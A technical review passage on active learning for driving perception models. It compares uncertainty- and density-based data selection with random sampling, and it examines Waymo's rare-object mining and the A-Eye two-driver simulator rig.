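A small lead in accuracy can save many labels. At 25,000 labels, entropy leads random choice by only 1.8 points, but random choice gained just 1.9 points from its last 6,000 labels, and entropy had already beaten its final result with 19,000. Interpolating between the rows, random choice needs about 1.4 times as many labels as entropy to reach the same accuracy. That is less than the factor of 1.8 that Beck and colleagues report, though results varied by about a point between runs. The 0.4 points in Mittal and colleagues' test are the spread among the selection methods, which could all be saving labels to a similar degree.

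Later comparisons found advantages of similar size. In *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2022) re-implemented 19 methods and trained the same network, without pretraining, for each. On standard image tasks, selecting images by uncertainty generally gave accuracy 1–3% above random choice, averaged over the whole labelling process, and no uncertainty score was significantly better than the others. Random choice sometimes did better. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it averaged 25.8%, compared with 23.4% for entropy. On chest X-rays, one uncertainty score finished about four points below random choice.

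*The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) is the most recent direct re-test. It used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of six kinds of place, added 500 labels per round up to totals of 10,000, 30,000 and 20,000 respectively, and repeated every experiment 20 times. Selection alone improved average accuracy by 1–4% over random choice, while augmentation and pretraining improved the random baseline by up to 60%. The pretrained networks had been trained either on ImageNet or on the unlabelled images, where they learnt to match altered copies of the same picture.

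When both used the best combination of augmentation and pretraining, uncertainty methods still beat random choice by a statistically significant margin. Core-set selection, which selects only for diversity, did not consistently beat random choice. Active learning also takes more computing, because it needs 20 rounds of training for CIFAR-10 and 60 for CIFAR-100. Werner and colleagues therefore recommend it as a last step, for developers who need the final few percentage points. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active learning with random choice for selecting language models' preference data, where pretraining is also strong.

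Leads this small are easy to confuse with noise. According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), published results for random choice differ by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. Ji and colleagues (2023) write in *Randomness Is the Root of All Evil* that the random starting set and the network's initial weights can also strongly affect how well a method appears to work.

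Ordinary tuning also matters. Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, tuned the learning rate, one other training setting and the augmentation on a small validation set. Their network reached about 44% accuracy with 200 labels, while an earlier study needed 1,000 labels for the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their tuned random baseline beat the published results of several recent selection methods.

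### What augmentation can and cannot replace

Augmentation replaces part of what selection does, and BADGE helps show which part. Like NVIDIA's gradient score, BADGE measures how training on an image would change the output layer. A large change suggests that the model is uncertain about the image, and changes in different directions suggest that the model would learn different things from two images. BADGE then uses k-means++ to pick images with large and varied changes.

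Beck and colleagues found that BADGE beat plain entropy without augmentation, but that the two methods did not differ significantly with flips and crops. They suggest that augmentation already supplies the diversity BADGE is designed to find. Entropy was also faster, with selection taking three minutes over the whole experiment compared with an hour for BADGE.

This changed when the pool contained many duplicates. Beck and colleagues kept 5,000 unique images and filled the rest of the 50,000 with copies of a smaller set, repeating each image up to 20 times. Entropy became steadily worse as the number of copies rose, whereas BADGE held up and increased its advantage over random choice. The result was the same when the copies were slightly shifted or cropped, which made them more like neighbouring frames of a video. All of these runs used augmentation, but flipping near-identical frames does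 not turn them into separate encounters.

Augmentation also depends on what people have already labelled. Flipping a thousand pictures of cars produces more views of cars but no wheelchair users. Tran, Do and colleagues (2019) argue in *Bayesian Generative Active Deep Learning* that augmentation produces samples indiscriminately and that the model may learn little from many of them. They combine it with active learning so that the artificial samples are informative too. *ActiveAugment* (2026) selects among the alterations themselves and trains the network on those that most easily disrupt its predictions. Neither approach replaces a search for kinds of object missing from the labelled data, although a developer can also generate whole scenes, as OpenLongTail does.

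### Examples that the model cannot learn

Active learning may do no better than random choice if the pool contains many examples that the model cannot learn. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. They used five models and four datasets, with pools of 4,000 to 900,000 questions. They started with 5% to 50% of the pool labelled and added another 10% in each round. No method reliably beat random choice, and some did worse.

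To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on a whole labelled pool and recorded its confidence in the right answer after each pass through the data. For 25–30% of the examples, confidence started low and stayed low. They inspected a random 100 of these from two datasets, and all belonged to a few recognisable groups, which they call collective outliers. Some questions required the model to read text in the picture or to know something the picture did not show. Others had no single right answer, such as "What is on the shelf?" when several things were on it.

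With random choice, these outliers make up 25–30% of each batch. An uncertainty score ranks them near the top, and since each batch was a tenth of the pool, they could fill the first two or three batches entirely. In the experiments, the selection methods picked a large share of them early and turned to easier examples only when the outliers ran low. Labelling them did not help, because the model's predictions for the next ones remained just as uncertain.

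Scoring by disagreement does not solve this, because BALD, which computes mutual information from repeated runs with dropout, also chose the outliers. The outliers do not quite fit the division into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty either. A question that asks for the first word on a black car is not ambiguous in the way that a question with several right answers is. A model that could read would learn to answer it, but more labels of the same kind do not help a model that lacks this ability.

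When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly outliers, active learning became two to three times as label-efficient as random choice. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. This supports their explanation but doesn't fully isolate it, since outliers made up at most 30% of the pool and therefore at most 60% of the removed examples. Removing outliers this way helps diagnose the problem but isn't a practical filter, because finding them required labels for the whole pool.

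For driving, the obvious counterpart is a distant figure of a few blurred pixels. But dropping everything that is hard for the current model would be risky, because some of those images may show the corner cases the developer is looking for, and a better model may be able to learn them. Waymo's rare-object search, the next case, is meant to separate rare objects from merely hard ones.

### Few labels and many labels

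The most useful examples to label depend on how much the model has already learnt. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) found, in theory and in experiments, that it is better to choose examples that are more typical than a random sample when labels are few, and less typical when labels are many. A detector trained on five bicycles has learnt little about how bicycles look, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to which images to label. An ordinary bicycle seen from the side will probably improve it more than one half hidden behind a van, but the hidden one is more useful once the detector has been trained on thousands of ordinary bicycles.

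*How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) reverses TypiClust, a method that picks typical images, so that it picks atypical ones. On CIFAR-10, the reversed method beat random choice when labels were plentiful. The paper also introduces SelectAL, a procedure for testing which of the two strategies suits the current labelling budget.

Mittal and colleagues tested selection methods with few labels, adding 250 per round on CIFAR-10, up to 2,000, and 500 per round on CIFAR-100, up to 4,000. None of the methods consistently beat random choice, and some did considerably worse. They suspect, but did not test, that the chosen images no longer resembled the real distribution and that this did more harm than the interesting images did good.

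Lüth and colleagues are less pessimistic. They started with as few as five labels per class and tuned the network first. When networks were trained from scratch, the small starting set hurt only entropy-based selection. BADGE matched or beat random choice in every setting. Mittal and colleagues did not test BADGE, so the two results are compatible. Some of the earlier failures may come from poorly tuned networks or unsuitable scores.

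Features from a pretrained model can also guide the choice of the first images to label, since extracting them requires no labels, but they have not made that choice reliable. *MedCAL-Bench* (2025) compared seven selection methods on medical images using features from SAM, a large pretrained vision model. On skin images, random choice scored 71.15 on average and the best method 71.18. TypiClust had the worst result of the seven on breast images (76.9, compared with 79.5 for random choice) but the best on chest X-rays (90.5, compared with 89.0).

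*Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) also uses pretrained features to choose the first batch, and argues that a good start improves results in later rounds. In a test by Beck and colleagues, however, a more representative starting set of 1,000 images raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.8%, but the advantage was gone after entropy sampling had added another 3,000 images. A careful first batch seems most worthwhile when the budget will soon run out.

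### Do driving recordings resemble the benchmarks?

Defenders of active learning can reply that most of these tests use pools in which random choice is likely to work well. CIFAR-10 was built with most of the redundancy removed and the classes balanced, so 5,000 random training images include about 500 from each class. In driving recordings, 5,000 randomly chosen images may miss a rare scene entirely.

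Tests on less tidy data largely support this reply. Besides the two CIFAR datasets, Lüth and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class is 50 times as frequent as the rarest, a skin lesion dataset, and MIO-TCD, an unbalanced dataset of vehicle images. Selection generally brought larger gains on the unbalanced data, even with few labels. They also showed the baseline network rare classes more often during training, so repetition alone does not explain these gains. It may explain about half of the lead in NVIDIA's offline study.

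The alternatives to selection also did less well on unbalanced data. Pretraining on the unlabelled images helped throughout, although it reduced selection's advantage. Semi-supervised training considerably improved results only on the balanced CIFAR datasets, and it took about 80 times as long as ordinary training. Selection helped in the settings where semi-supervised training did not, so Mittal and colleagues' finding that semi-supervised learning makes better use of the unlabelled pool may not hold for unbalanced data.

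*Best Practices in Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) tested active learning on driving data. The task was to choose 3,000 images for labelling, in three rounds of 1,000, from about 40,000 highly redundant images in the A2D2 dataset. Selecting from all the images worked better than the common shortcut of thinning out the video first, for instance by keeping only frames some time apart. The best method combined core-set selection with semi-supervised training. This test is more informative about redundancy than NVIDIA's night-time test, which had no baseline using thinned-out video.

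Safety work on driving meets several of the conditions that favour active learning. The pool is redundant and unbalanced, labels are expensive, and developers usually have many labels already. Lüth and colleagues expect the largest benefit where a class matters more than its frequency suggests, such as pedestrians lying in the road. A gain of a few points may also justify the extra computing if it comes from the hard cases. For a newly discovered kind of object, though, the model has few labels even if it has millions for cars. The results on small budgets suggest collecting ordinary examples of the new object first and relying on uncertainty later.

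Selection also can't find many examples of a case that the recordings barely contain. When Beck and colleagues reduced the pool from 3,000 to 1,000 images per class, active learning's advantage over random choice shrank. They reduced all classes equally, so they did not test one rare class among common ones, but the limit probably applies there too.

A developer also cannot assume that a method with good benchmark results will work on new data. On MIO-TCD, entropy did worse than random choice when the network was trained from scratch, and BALD did worse when the network was pretrained. NVIDIA's version of mutual information with dropout had also done worse than random choice. Lüth and colleagues point out that developers can't just try several methods on their own pool, because each method would need its own set of labels, which would use up the savings. They recommend BADGE because it never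 did worse than random choice in their tests.

Nearly all of these results are averages, which can hide the failures that matter most for safety. Zhan and colleagues tested this on Waterbird, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. A network can score well by recognising the background and then fail on a land bird over water. Without pretraining, several selection methods made this bias worse as they added data. Pretraining largely fixed the problem for these methods. Two more elaborate methods, which had performed best on some of the other datasets, still did poorly on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, with or without pretraining.

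For a perception model, the equivalent would be to report results separately for cases such as pedestrians at night. The fairest test would also include a random batch from the same recordings, trained with the same augmentation, pretraining and extra weight for rare classes. Labeling that batch costs money, but the comparison would show whether the selection score added anything beyond what better training could achieve.

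## Waymo's rare-object search: separating rare from hard

Karamcheti and colleagues needed labels for the whole pool to identify the questions their model would never learn. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Waymo researchers Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) try to make a similar distinction before anyone labels the data, by separating rare objects from hard ones. Rare objects cause epistemic uncertainty, which more labels can reduce, while hard ones, such as distant or half-hidden cars, cause aleatoric uncertainty, which more labels can't reduce.

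Waymo's search targets objects that are rare within their class. In the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of 1,150 recordings of 20 seconds each, a flatbed trailer has the same label as a family car, "vehicle". Counting labels per class therefore cannot show that flatbed trailers are scarce, and a selection method that favours rare classes gives them no preference. Trained on all the labels, Waymo's detector reached an AP of 0.900 on vehicles between 3 and 7 metres long, which make up about 96% of the total, but only 0.602 on longer ones.

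### Rarity as low density

The first of two methods, which Jiang and colleagues call data-centric, measures how densely the known objects cluster around a new one. Schmidt and colleagues' fog detector applied the same idea to whole images, whereas Waymo's method applies it to single objects:

1. Train a detector on the labelled recordings and run it over both the labelled and the unlabelled ones.
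2. For every box that the detector draws, crop the matching region from its internal map of the scene, which shows the surroundings from above. Keep the highest value of each feature in that region, which gives one vector per object.
3. Compress the vector to ten numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the objects vary most, and put all ten on the same scale.
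4. Fit a normalizing flow to these vectors and use it to estimate how common each one is.

A normalizing flow is a network that learns a reversible mapping from the data to a simple bell-shaped cloud of points, whose density is known everywhere. Where many vectors lie close together, the flow has to spread them out to fit the cloud. Where there are few, it squeezes the space between them. The density at a vector x therefore depends on the point z where it lands and on how much the flow stretches the space around it:

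log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|,

where the last term contains the stretching factor. The rarity score is −log p(x).

For example, a flow with one feature instead of ten might map a saloon car to z = 1 and a flatbed trailer to z = −1. The bell curve has the same height, 0.24, at both points. Near the car, the flow stretches the axis fivefold, so the density is 1.21 and the rarity score is −0.19. Near the trailer, it shrinks the axis to a tenth, so the density is 0.024 and the score is 3.7, which ranks the trailer as much rarer.

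Earlier attempts to find unfamiliar images with normalizing flows often failed because flows trained on raw pixels respond to local texture and can assign unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by fitting the flow to the detector's features. To check this approach, they tested a flow trained on vehicles with pedestrians and with vehicles from Kirkland, a mostly rainy part of the dataset from a different area. The flow assigned the Kirkland vehicles a lower probability than the vehicles it was trained on, and pedestrians a much lower probability still.

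### Disagreement, minus the hard objects

The second method, called model-centric, starts from ensemble disagreement, as NVIDIA's system did. Five detectors each assign an object a confidence value, with 0 for a miss, and the variance of the five values measures the total uncertainty. The method then sets this score to zero unless the object has more than 200 lidar points and is less than 50 metres away.

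If the five detectors output 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the variance is 0.168. An oddly shaped lorry 20 metres away keeps this score, while a blurry shape at 80 metres with the same five outputs gets zero. A distant lorry may return only a dozen lidar points, much like a van or a bush at that range. The detectors would probably still disagree about such shapes after training on a thousand more of them, because the points needed to tell them apart are missing. Heavily occluded objects have the same problem.

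Jiang and colleagues also combined the two methods by applying this filter to the density score.

### Labelling one track at a time

A track is the series of boxes that follows one object through a recording. Labelling tools let people annotate a whole track at once, so the cost depends more on the number of tracks than on the number of frames. Waymo's procedure therefore spends its budget on whole tracks, starting with the detection that has the highest rarity score. A person checks that the object exists and labels its track. The procedure then removes all other detections that overlap with this track and repeats these steps with the next-highest score until the budget runs out.

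This keeps one strange lorry from filling the batch with near-identical frames, a problem that NVIDIA needed diversity sampling to reduce. It also makes the filter less strict than it sounds, because a lorry that first appears at 80 metres can qualify once the car has come closer, and people then label it in the distant frames as well.

The recordings still contain many unlabelled objects, and a detector trained on such frames would learn to treat those objects as background. In the simpler experiments, the detector itself fills in the missing labels. In the others, a stronger automatic labeller fills them in. It combines five lidar frames instead of one, links the boxes into tracks and then refines them. It is trained on the same human labels as the detector, but it can be slow because it never has to run in a car.

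### What the search found

Jiang and colleagues kept the labels for a random 10% of the training recordings and hid the rest. Each method could then choose 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those in the unlabelled recordings. A random selection would include about 33 vehicles longer than 7 metres, while the ensemble's selection included 174 and the combined method's included 404.

The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5. The two "oracle" methods use the hidden labels, which a real search could not do.

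| How the extra tracks were chosen | Who labelled the rest | Large vehicles among them | AP, all | AP, regular | AP, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra tracks | Detector | – | 0.854 | 0.864 | 0.350 |
| Random choice | Detector | 2.6% | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.355 |
| Ensemble variance | Detector | 13.7% | 0.869 | 0.879 | 0.353 |
| Oracle Hard | Detector | – | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.341 |
| Oracle Size | Detector | 100% | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.583 |
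| Largest predicted boxes | Detector | – | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.498 |
| Model-centric | Detector | 24.6% | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.478 |
| Data-centric | Detector | 30.6% | 0.882 | 0.888 | 0.483 |
| No extra tracks | Automatic labeller | – | 0.902 | 0.910 | 0.419 |
| Data-centric | Automatic labeller | 30.6% | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.533 |
| Combined | Automatic labeller | 31.9% | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| All tracks | People | – | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.602 |

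Oracle Hard, which selected the tracks that the detector had got most wrong, had the lowest AP on large vehicles of any method, slightly below a detector with no extra labels. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selecting by error mostly brings in hard objects that don't improve the model. They don't report how much results varied between repeated runs, so the differences among the four lowest figures may be noise, but Oracle Hard clearly brought no benefit on large vehicles.

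The ensemble found 174 large vehicles, five times as many as random choice, but AP on large vehicles did not improve. Many of those vehicles may have been far away or half hidden. AP rose to 0.478 once the filter had removed such objects. However, the filter also raised the number of large vehicles to 312, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from training on more large vehicles and how much from training on clearer ones.

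With the automatic labeller and only 10% of the human labels, the detector scored 0.910 on regular vehicles, slightly better than the 0.900 it scored with all the human labels. On large vehicles it scored only 0.419, compared with 0.602 with all the human labels. Choosing tracks carefully helps mostly with large vehicles.

The paper's headline gain of 30.97% is a relative increase in AP on large vehicles, from 0.4359 to 0.5709, or 13.5 points. The detectors behind these two scores were both trained with 13% of the human labels and the automatic labeller, but only the second used the search for rare objects. The 0.4359 baseline is fair, and stricter than the 0.419 in the table, which would have made the gain 36%.

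### How close 16% of the labels comes to all of them

Doubling the budget to 6% of the remaining tracks brought AP on large vehicles to 0.612, slightly above the result with full labelling. Jiang and colleagues therefore write that their method reaches "full parity" with as little as 16% of human labels. That holds for an IoU of 0.5, and they also published results for 0.7.

| Human labels | Large vehicles, IoU 0.5 | Large vehicles, IoU 0.7 | Rarest 5%, IoU 0.7 |
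|---|---|---|---|
| 10% + 3% | 0.571 | 0.423 | 0.126 |
| 10% + 6% | 0.612 | 0.415 | 0.126 |
| 10% + 9% | 0.606 | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| 100% | 0.602 | 0.458 | 0.178 |

At the stricter threshold, the detector trained on 16% of the labels matched the one trained on all of them for vehicles overall (0.729 and 0.730), but not for large or rare vehicles. It apparently found most of the long vehicles but often misjudged where they ended, which matters when a self-driving car has to pass one. Even the detector trained on all the labels did poorly on the rarest 5%.

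Pedestrians were harder. With 10% of the recordings and another 10% of the remaining pedestrian tracks labelled, the combined method reached an AP of 0.060 on the rarest 5%, compared with 0.038 for random choice and 0.111 for full labelling, all at an IoU of 0.5. The search helped here too, but the detector still missed or badly misplaced most of these pedestrians.

### Size as a stand-in for rarity

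The dataset has no labels for "unusual vehicle", so Jiang and colleagues used length as a substitute. This makes the results measurable but also easier to achieve with simpler methods. Selecting the largest predicted boxes gave an AP of 0.498 on large vehicles, better than either rarity method under the same conditions. A developer who only wanted to detect long vehicles better could skip the flow and the ensemble. However, the rarity methods did better across all vehicles (0.882 and 0.886, compared with 0.865), which suggests that they found useful examples other than long ones.

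The filter also favours large vehicles because they reflect more of the laser, whether or not they are rare. *GA-EIRFS* (Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues, 2026) reports that in nuScenes, another public driving dataset, a bus has 312 lidar points on average, a trailer 240 and a car 98. A minimum of 200 points would therefore raise the share of large vehicles even if it did not separate rare from hard. The density score alone does not have this problem, and 30.6% of its picks were large, so the filter is not responsible for the main result.

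Errors can also be rated as rare. The objects that the flow rated rarest included a motorcycle underneath a trailer and a truck's loading ramp, but also wrongly labelled boxes, some of them probably traffic cones marked as vehicles. In a search of unlabelled recordings, annotators catch detections of things that aren't there, though this takes some of their time. In labelled data, the ranking could help find mistakes. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of pedestrian annotations in KITTI, an older driving dataset, were missing or inaccurate. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres in other datasets, especially around fast-moving objects. These errors changed benchmark results by more than a new method typically improves them. Neither paper examined Waymo's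 labels, but errors of that kind would most affect the results at an IoU of 0.7.

Rarity is also a poor measure of danger. Like Schmidt and colleagues' definition of a corner case, the score does not measure relevance, so a flatbed trailer parked behind a fence may rank as high as one blocking the lane. Newer datasets add relevance as a separate condition. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, uses a vision-language model to rate each clip from 1 to 10. A clip gets a high rating only if the unusual thing makes the car do something different, such as brake or change lanes. A visible oddity the car can ignore gets a 3 or 4. *SearchAD* (2026) starts with a list of 90 rare classes, which its developers chose for their effect on driving, their danger or their place in regulations. Pets are on this list because they rarely appear in driving recordings, however common they are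 elsewhere. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a later Waymo dataset, a language model rated the rarity of whole scenes and took risk into account.

### Later tests of density

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that no ranking separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones better than low density does, if the unfamiliar ones are spread evenly over the feature space. Nobody can check this condition in advance, and whether it holds depends on the feature space. Stretching the space around a point lowers its density, so a change of coordinates can turn a common point into a rare one. Rescaling Waymo's ten numbers would not change the ranking, because it multiplies every density by the same factor, but using a different detector or a different number of components could.

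Järve and colleagues also estimated density in the features of an image classifier, and their results matched those of leading methods on a standard benchmark. However, the AUROC was 86.9 when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set and CIFAR-100 the unfamiliar one, and only 73.1 when the roles were reversed.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network learns only the features its task requires, and an unfamiliar object may not differ from familiar ones in those features. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and a distance-based score reached an AUROC of 53.7, hardly better than chance.

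This objection only partly applies to Waymo's method. A detector has to predict the size of each box, so its features must contain information about size, which probably helps the flow find long vehicles. But its training doesn't require it to represent a ladder sticking out of a van, for instance, so the flow may well overlook one. The large-vehicle test can't reveal such failures.

One way round this is to describe objects with a model trained on much more than driving. *VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) used a vision-language model to describe the camera images and chose scenes whose descriptions contained rare keywords. It followed Waymo's setup of 10% plus 3% but used a different detector. It reached an AP of 0.380 on vehicles of at least 8 metres, compared with 0.271 for a baseline named D-REM after Waymo's data-centric method. However, the paper describes this baseline as an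 uncertainty score from an ensemble of five models, which does not match Waymo's flow. If it was a plain ensemble, the baseline was a method that had done no better than random choice on large vehicles in Waymo's own test. The flow may therefore still be untested against keywords. On pedestrians up to 1.4 metres tall, combining the keyword and baseline scores worked best, with an AP of 0.216, compared with 0.187 for keywords alone and 0.152 for the baseline.

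Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, also use language instead of density. They train a small network to match each object's lidar features to a text such as "This object is a pedestrian", and flag objects that match none of the known classes well. This suits objects the detector has no class for, such as a deer. It is less suited to Waymo's problem, because a rare vehicle such as a flatbed trailer may still match "vehicle" well.

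Searching for rarity in general may also be less effective than searching for something specific. In *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, Tsujimoto (2025) trained detectors on 20% of nuScenes, half chosen at random and half selected by a search. A fully random 20% gave a mean AP of 0.433. Selecting scenes with any unusual object, judged by image features and captions, raised it to 0.440, and selecting scenes with bicycles and motorcycles raised it to 0.447. AP on bicycles rose from 0.075 to 0.112 with the specific search but only to 0.078 with the general one. Oracle Size had a similar advantage in Waymo's test. A general search is still the only option for objects nobody has thought to name.

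### Objects that are both rare and hard

Ahmed and colleagues provide some independent support for treating rarity and difficulty as separate. They scored the difficulty of each of the ten nuScenes classes by how many lidar points its objects have, how thinly these points cover the surface and how irregular the surface is. This score had almost no correlation with rarity (0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1).

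Their other results weaken the case for discarding everything hard. They trained a detector on frames with rare classes more often, and repeated those frames even more if the rare class was also hard for lidar to detect. Trailers and bicycles are both rare, but a bicycle has only 17 lidar points on average, so accounting for difficulty raised its weight from 2.6 to 5.6 and the trailer's only from 2.1 to 2.6. In one pair of full training runs, AP on bicycles rose from 0.306 to 0.359. Mean AP rose in all four pairs, by 0.9 points on average. In shorter runs, repetition based on rarity alone had no effect on mean AP, so the extra weight for difficulty seems to have made the difference. The gains did not carry over reliably to KITTI, where the rarest class had only 734 examples to repeat.

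This experiment reused existing labels, so it doesn't directly show that new labels for such objects are worth paying for. But it suggests that a detector can still learn from objects with few lidar points if its training data included too few of them. Waymo's filter for vehicles would discard both the average bicycle in nuScenes and the average pedestrian, which has 12 points. The two datasets were recorded with different lidars, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but Jiang and colleagues evidently met the same problem, because they lowered the minimum for pedestrians from 200 points to 10.

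## The A-Eye driving rig: letting people mark the dangerous scenes

In *A-Eye* (2022), Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk let people judge danger, which neither model disagreement nor rarity measures. In their driving rig, one person drives while seeing the road only through a perception model's output, and a second person takes over when the driving becomes dangerous. The moments before each takeover become training data.

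### One car, two drivers

The rig has two seats, each with a steering wheel, pedals and a screen, and both control the same car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The first person, the semantic driver, has a screen that shows only the output of Fast-SCNN, a segmentation network, with each class in its own colour, plus the car's speed and the state of the traffic light. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, the semantic driver sees only road where the pedestrian is.

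The second person, the safety driver, sees the original picture and acts like a driving instructor. Their controls always override the semantic driver's. When they intervene, the run ends and the computer saves the last three seconds as 30 frames. CARLA supplies the correct class of every pixel, so nobody has to label the frames.

Because a person does the planning, a near-collision usually points to a perception error rather than a badly designed driving program. The drivers could still make mistakes or intervene unnecessarily, so after each intervention they recorded one of four reasons: an overlooked pedestrian, an overlooked vehicle, a broken traffic rule or boredom.

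Kowol and colleagues stopped training the network after 5 passes through the data, rather than the full 200, because a well-trained network would have caused few interventions. The undertrained network recognised the road and nearby road users but was poor at distant objects, and the safety driver had to step in every 3.34 km on average. The researchers cite a figure of about one accident per 67,600 km for self-driving test cars. An intervention is much less serious than an accident, but the rig clearly produces dangerous scenes quickly.

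The shortcut works only if scenes that defeat a weak network also help a strong one, which isn't obvious.

### How much the corner cases added

To find out, Kowol and colleagues fully trained new networks on three datasets of equal size. The first contained 5,100 frames of ordinary simulated driving. For the second, they replaced 1,500 of these frames with frames from 50 corner cases involving pedestrians. This also raised the average number of pedestrian pixels per scene from about 3,600 to 6,200, which could improve the networks by itself. The third dataset therefore had no corner cases but nearly as many pedestrian pixels, about 6,100 per scene.

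They tested the networks on 21 further corner cases and 21 ordinary scenes, and averaged the results over five experiments.

| Training data | Pedestrian IoU, dangerous scenes | Pedestrian IoU, ordinary scenes | mIoU, dangerous scenes | mIoU, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.460 | 0.494 | 0.695 | 0.761 |
| More pedestrians | 0.540 | 0.559 | 0.691 | 0.755 |
| Corner cases | 0.568 | 0.538 | 0.717 | 0.752 |

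On dangerous scenes, training on the corner cases raised pedestrian IoU by 0.108. Training on extra pedestrians alone raised it by 0.080, so about three quarters of the gain needed neither a rig nor a safety driver. The other 0.028 is the best estimate of what the human judgement of danger contributed. On ordinary scenes, the network trained on corner cases scored 0.020 lower than the one trained on extra pedestrians. Without a measure of how much results varied across the five experiments, it is hard to know whether differences this small are real.

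Kowol and colleagues write that extra pedestrians did not improve pedestrian IoU, and that corner cases improved it by 2.19%. Both statements fit the mIoU over all classes, not the figures for pedestrians.

The corner cases did well considering how repetitive they are. The 1,500 frames cover two and a half minutes of driving at ten frames a second, and they replaced 25 minutes of ordinary driving recorded at one frame a second. However, the dangerous test scenes were corner cases of the same kind, which favours the network trained on such scenes, much as NVIDIA's combined test set favoured the data the models had selected.

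### Forty-five events and two drivers

In a second campaign, the same two people drove with the three fully trained networks, without knowing which data each had been trained on. Because there were so few corner cases, the last column below gives a 95% confidence interval for the true distance per corner case, assuming that corner cases occur independently and at a constant rate.

| Training data | Distance driven | Corner cases | Reported mean per corner case | Total distance / corner cases | Compatible range |
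|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 121 km | 13 | 7.73 km | 9.3 km | 5.5–17.5 km |
| More pedestrians | 163 km | 21 | 7.52 km | 7.8 km | 5.1–12.5 km |
| Corner cases | 153 km | 11 | 13.84 km | 13.9 km | 7.8–27.9 km |

The network trained on corner cases lasted almost twice as long on average before a corner case as the others, according to the reported means. Dividing total distance by the number of corner cases reduces its lead over the network trained on natural data to a factor of 1.5, perhaps because the reported mean leaves out driving that ended without a corner case. If these two networks were equally safe, a lead at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 1.5-fold difference, the drivers would have needed roughly 95 corner cases per network, or more than 1,000 km of driving with each.

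The results also depend on the drivers, so longer drives with the same two people would not be enough. Both became more skilled with practice. They learnt to ignore small patches that the network marked as pedestrians or vehicles when earlier frames had shown nothing there. This made their driving smoother, but another pair might have braked for such patches, and a more nervous safety driver would have intervened more often. Practice may also have favoured whichever network they drove last. A better trial would use several pairs of drivers and give each pair the networks in random order.

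In *survAIval*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2023) used the rig again with more suitable statistics. They limited each of 160 drives to ten minutes and applied survival analysis, a method from medicine that counts a drive without a corner case as having lasted at least ten minutes. A network trained only on clear weather had 39 corner cases in 480 minutes of driving in clear weather, rain, fog and at night. One trained on all four conditions had 8 in the same time. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it is unsurprising because the first network's pedestrian IoU in fog was only 0.024.

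Kowol and colleagues also tested separate expert networks for rain, fog and night. Together, these had one corner case, compared with seven for the all-weather network in the same conditions over the same amount of time. The researchers tentatively prefer the expert networks but warn that the data points are few. The rig seems able to confirm a large improvement in perception within a few hundred kilometres, but not a modest one.

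### Building harm into the score

Ordinary IoU ignores danger too. A wrong pixel on a pedestrian in front of the car counts as much as one on a pedestrian far away. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, therefore give each wrong pixel a weight for its relevance:

IoU_w = TP / (TP + Σ w(i)),

where the sum covers every pixel i that the model wrongly assigned to the class or missed. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary IoU. Suppose a network finds 800 of a pedestrian's 1,000 pixels and adds no false ones. Its IoU is 0.80. If the missing pixels have a weight of 2, the score falls to 0.67, and with a weight of 0.5 it rises to 0.89.

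The weight combines N = 5 criteria,

w(i) = (1/N) Σ λ_n ω_n(i),

where ω_n(i) is the pixel's value on criterion n, from 0 to 2, and λ_n sets how much that criterion counts. A pixel gets a high value if

- there are many people around it;
- the network is unsure of its class;
- the predicted class is unusual in that part of the picture;
- a collision with the object could come soon;
- the confusion would be costly, judged by the injuries it could cause. Mistaking a person for drivable road costs most.

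The weighting barely changed a strong segmentation network's mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images, from 80.23% to 80.35%, but lowered it from 74.12% to 72.33% on a hand-picked set of corner cases. The drop was largest for unfamiliar surroundings (54.1% to 49.0%), while the score for unfamiliar objects rose slightly. The set has only three images of each type of corner case, so the ranking of types is not reliable.

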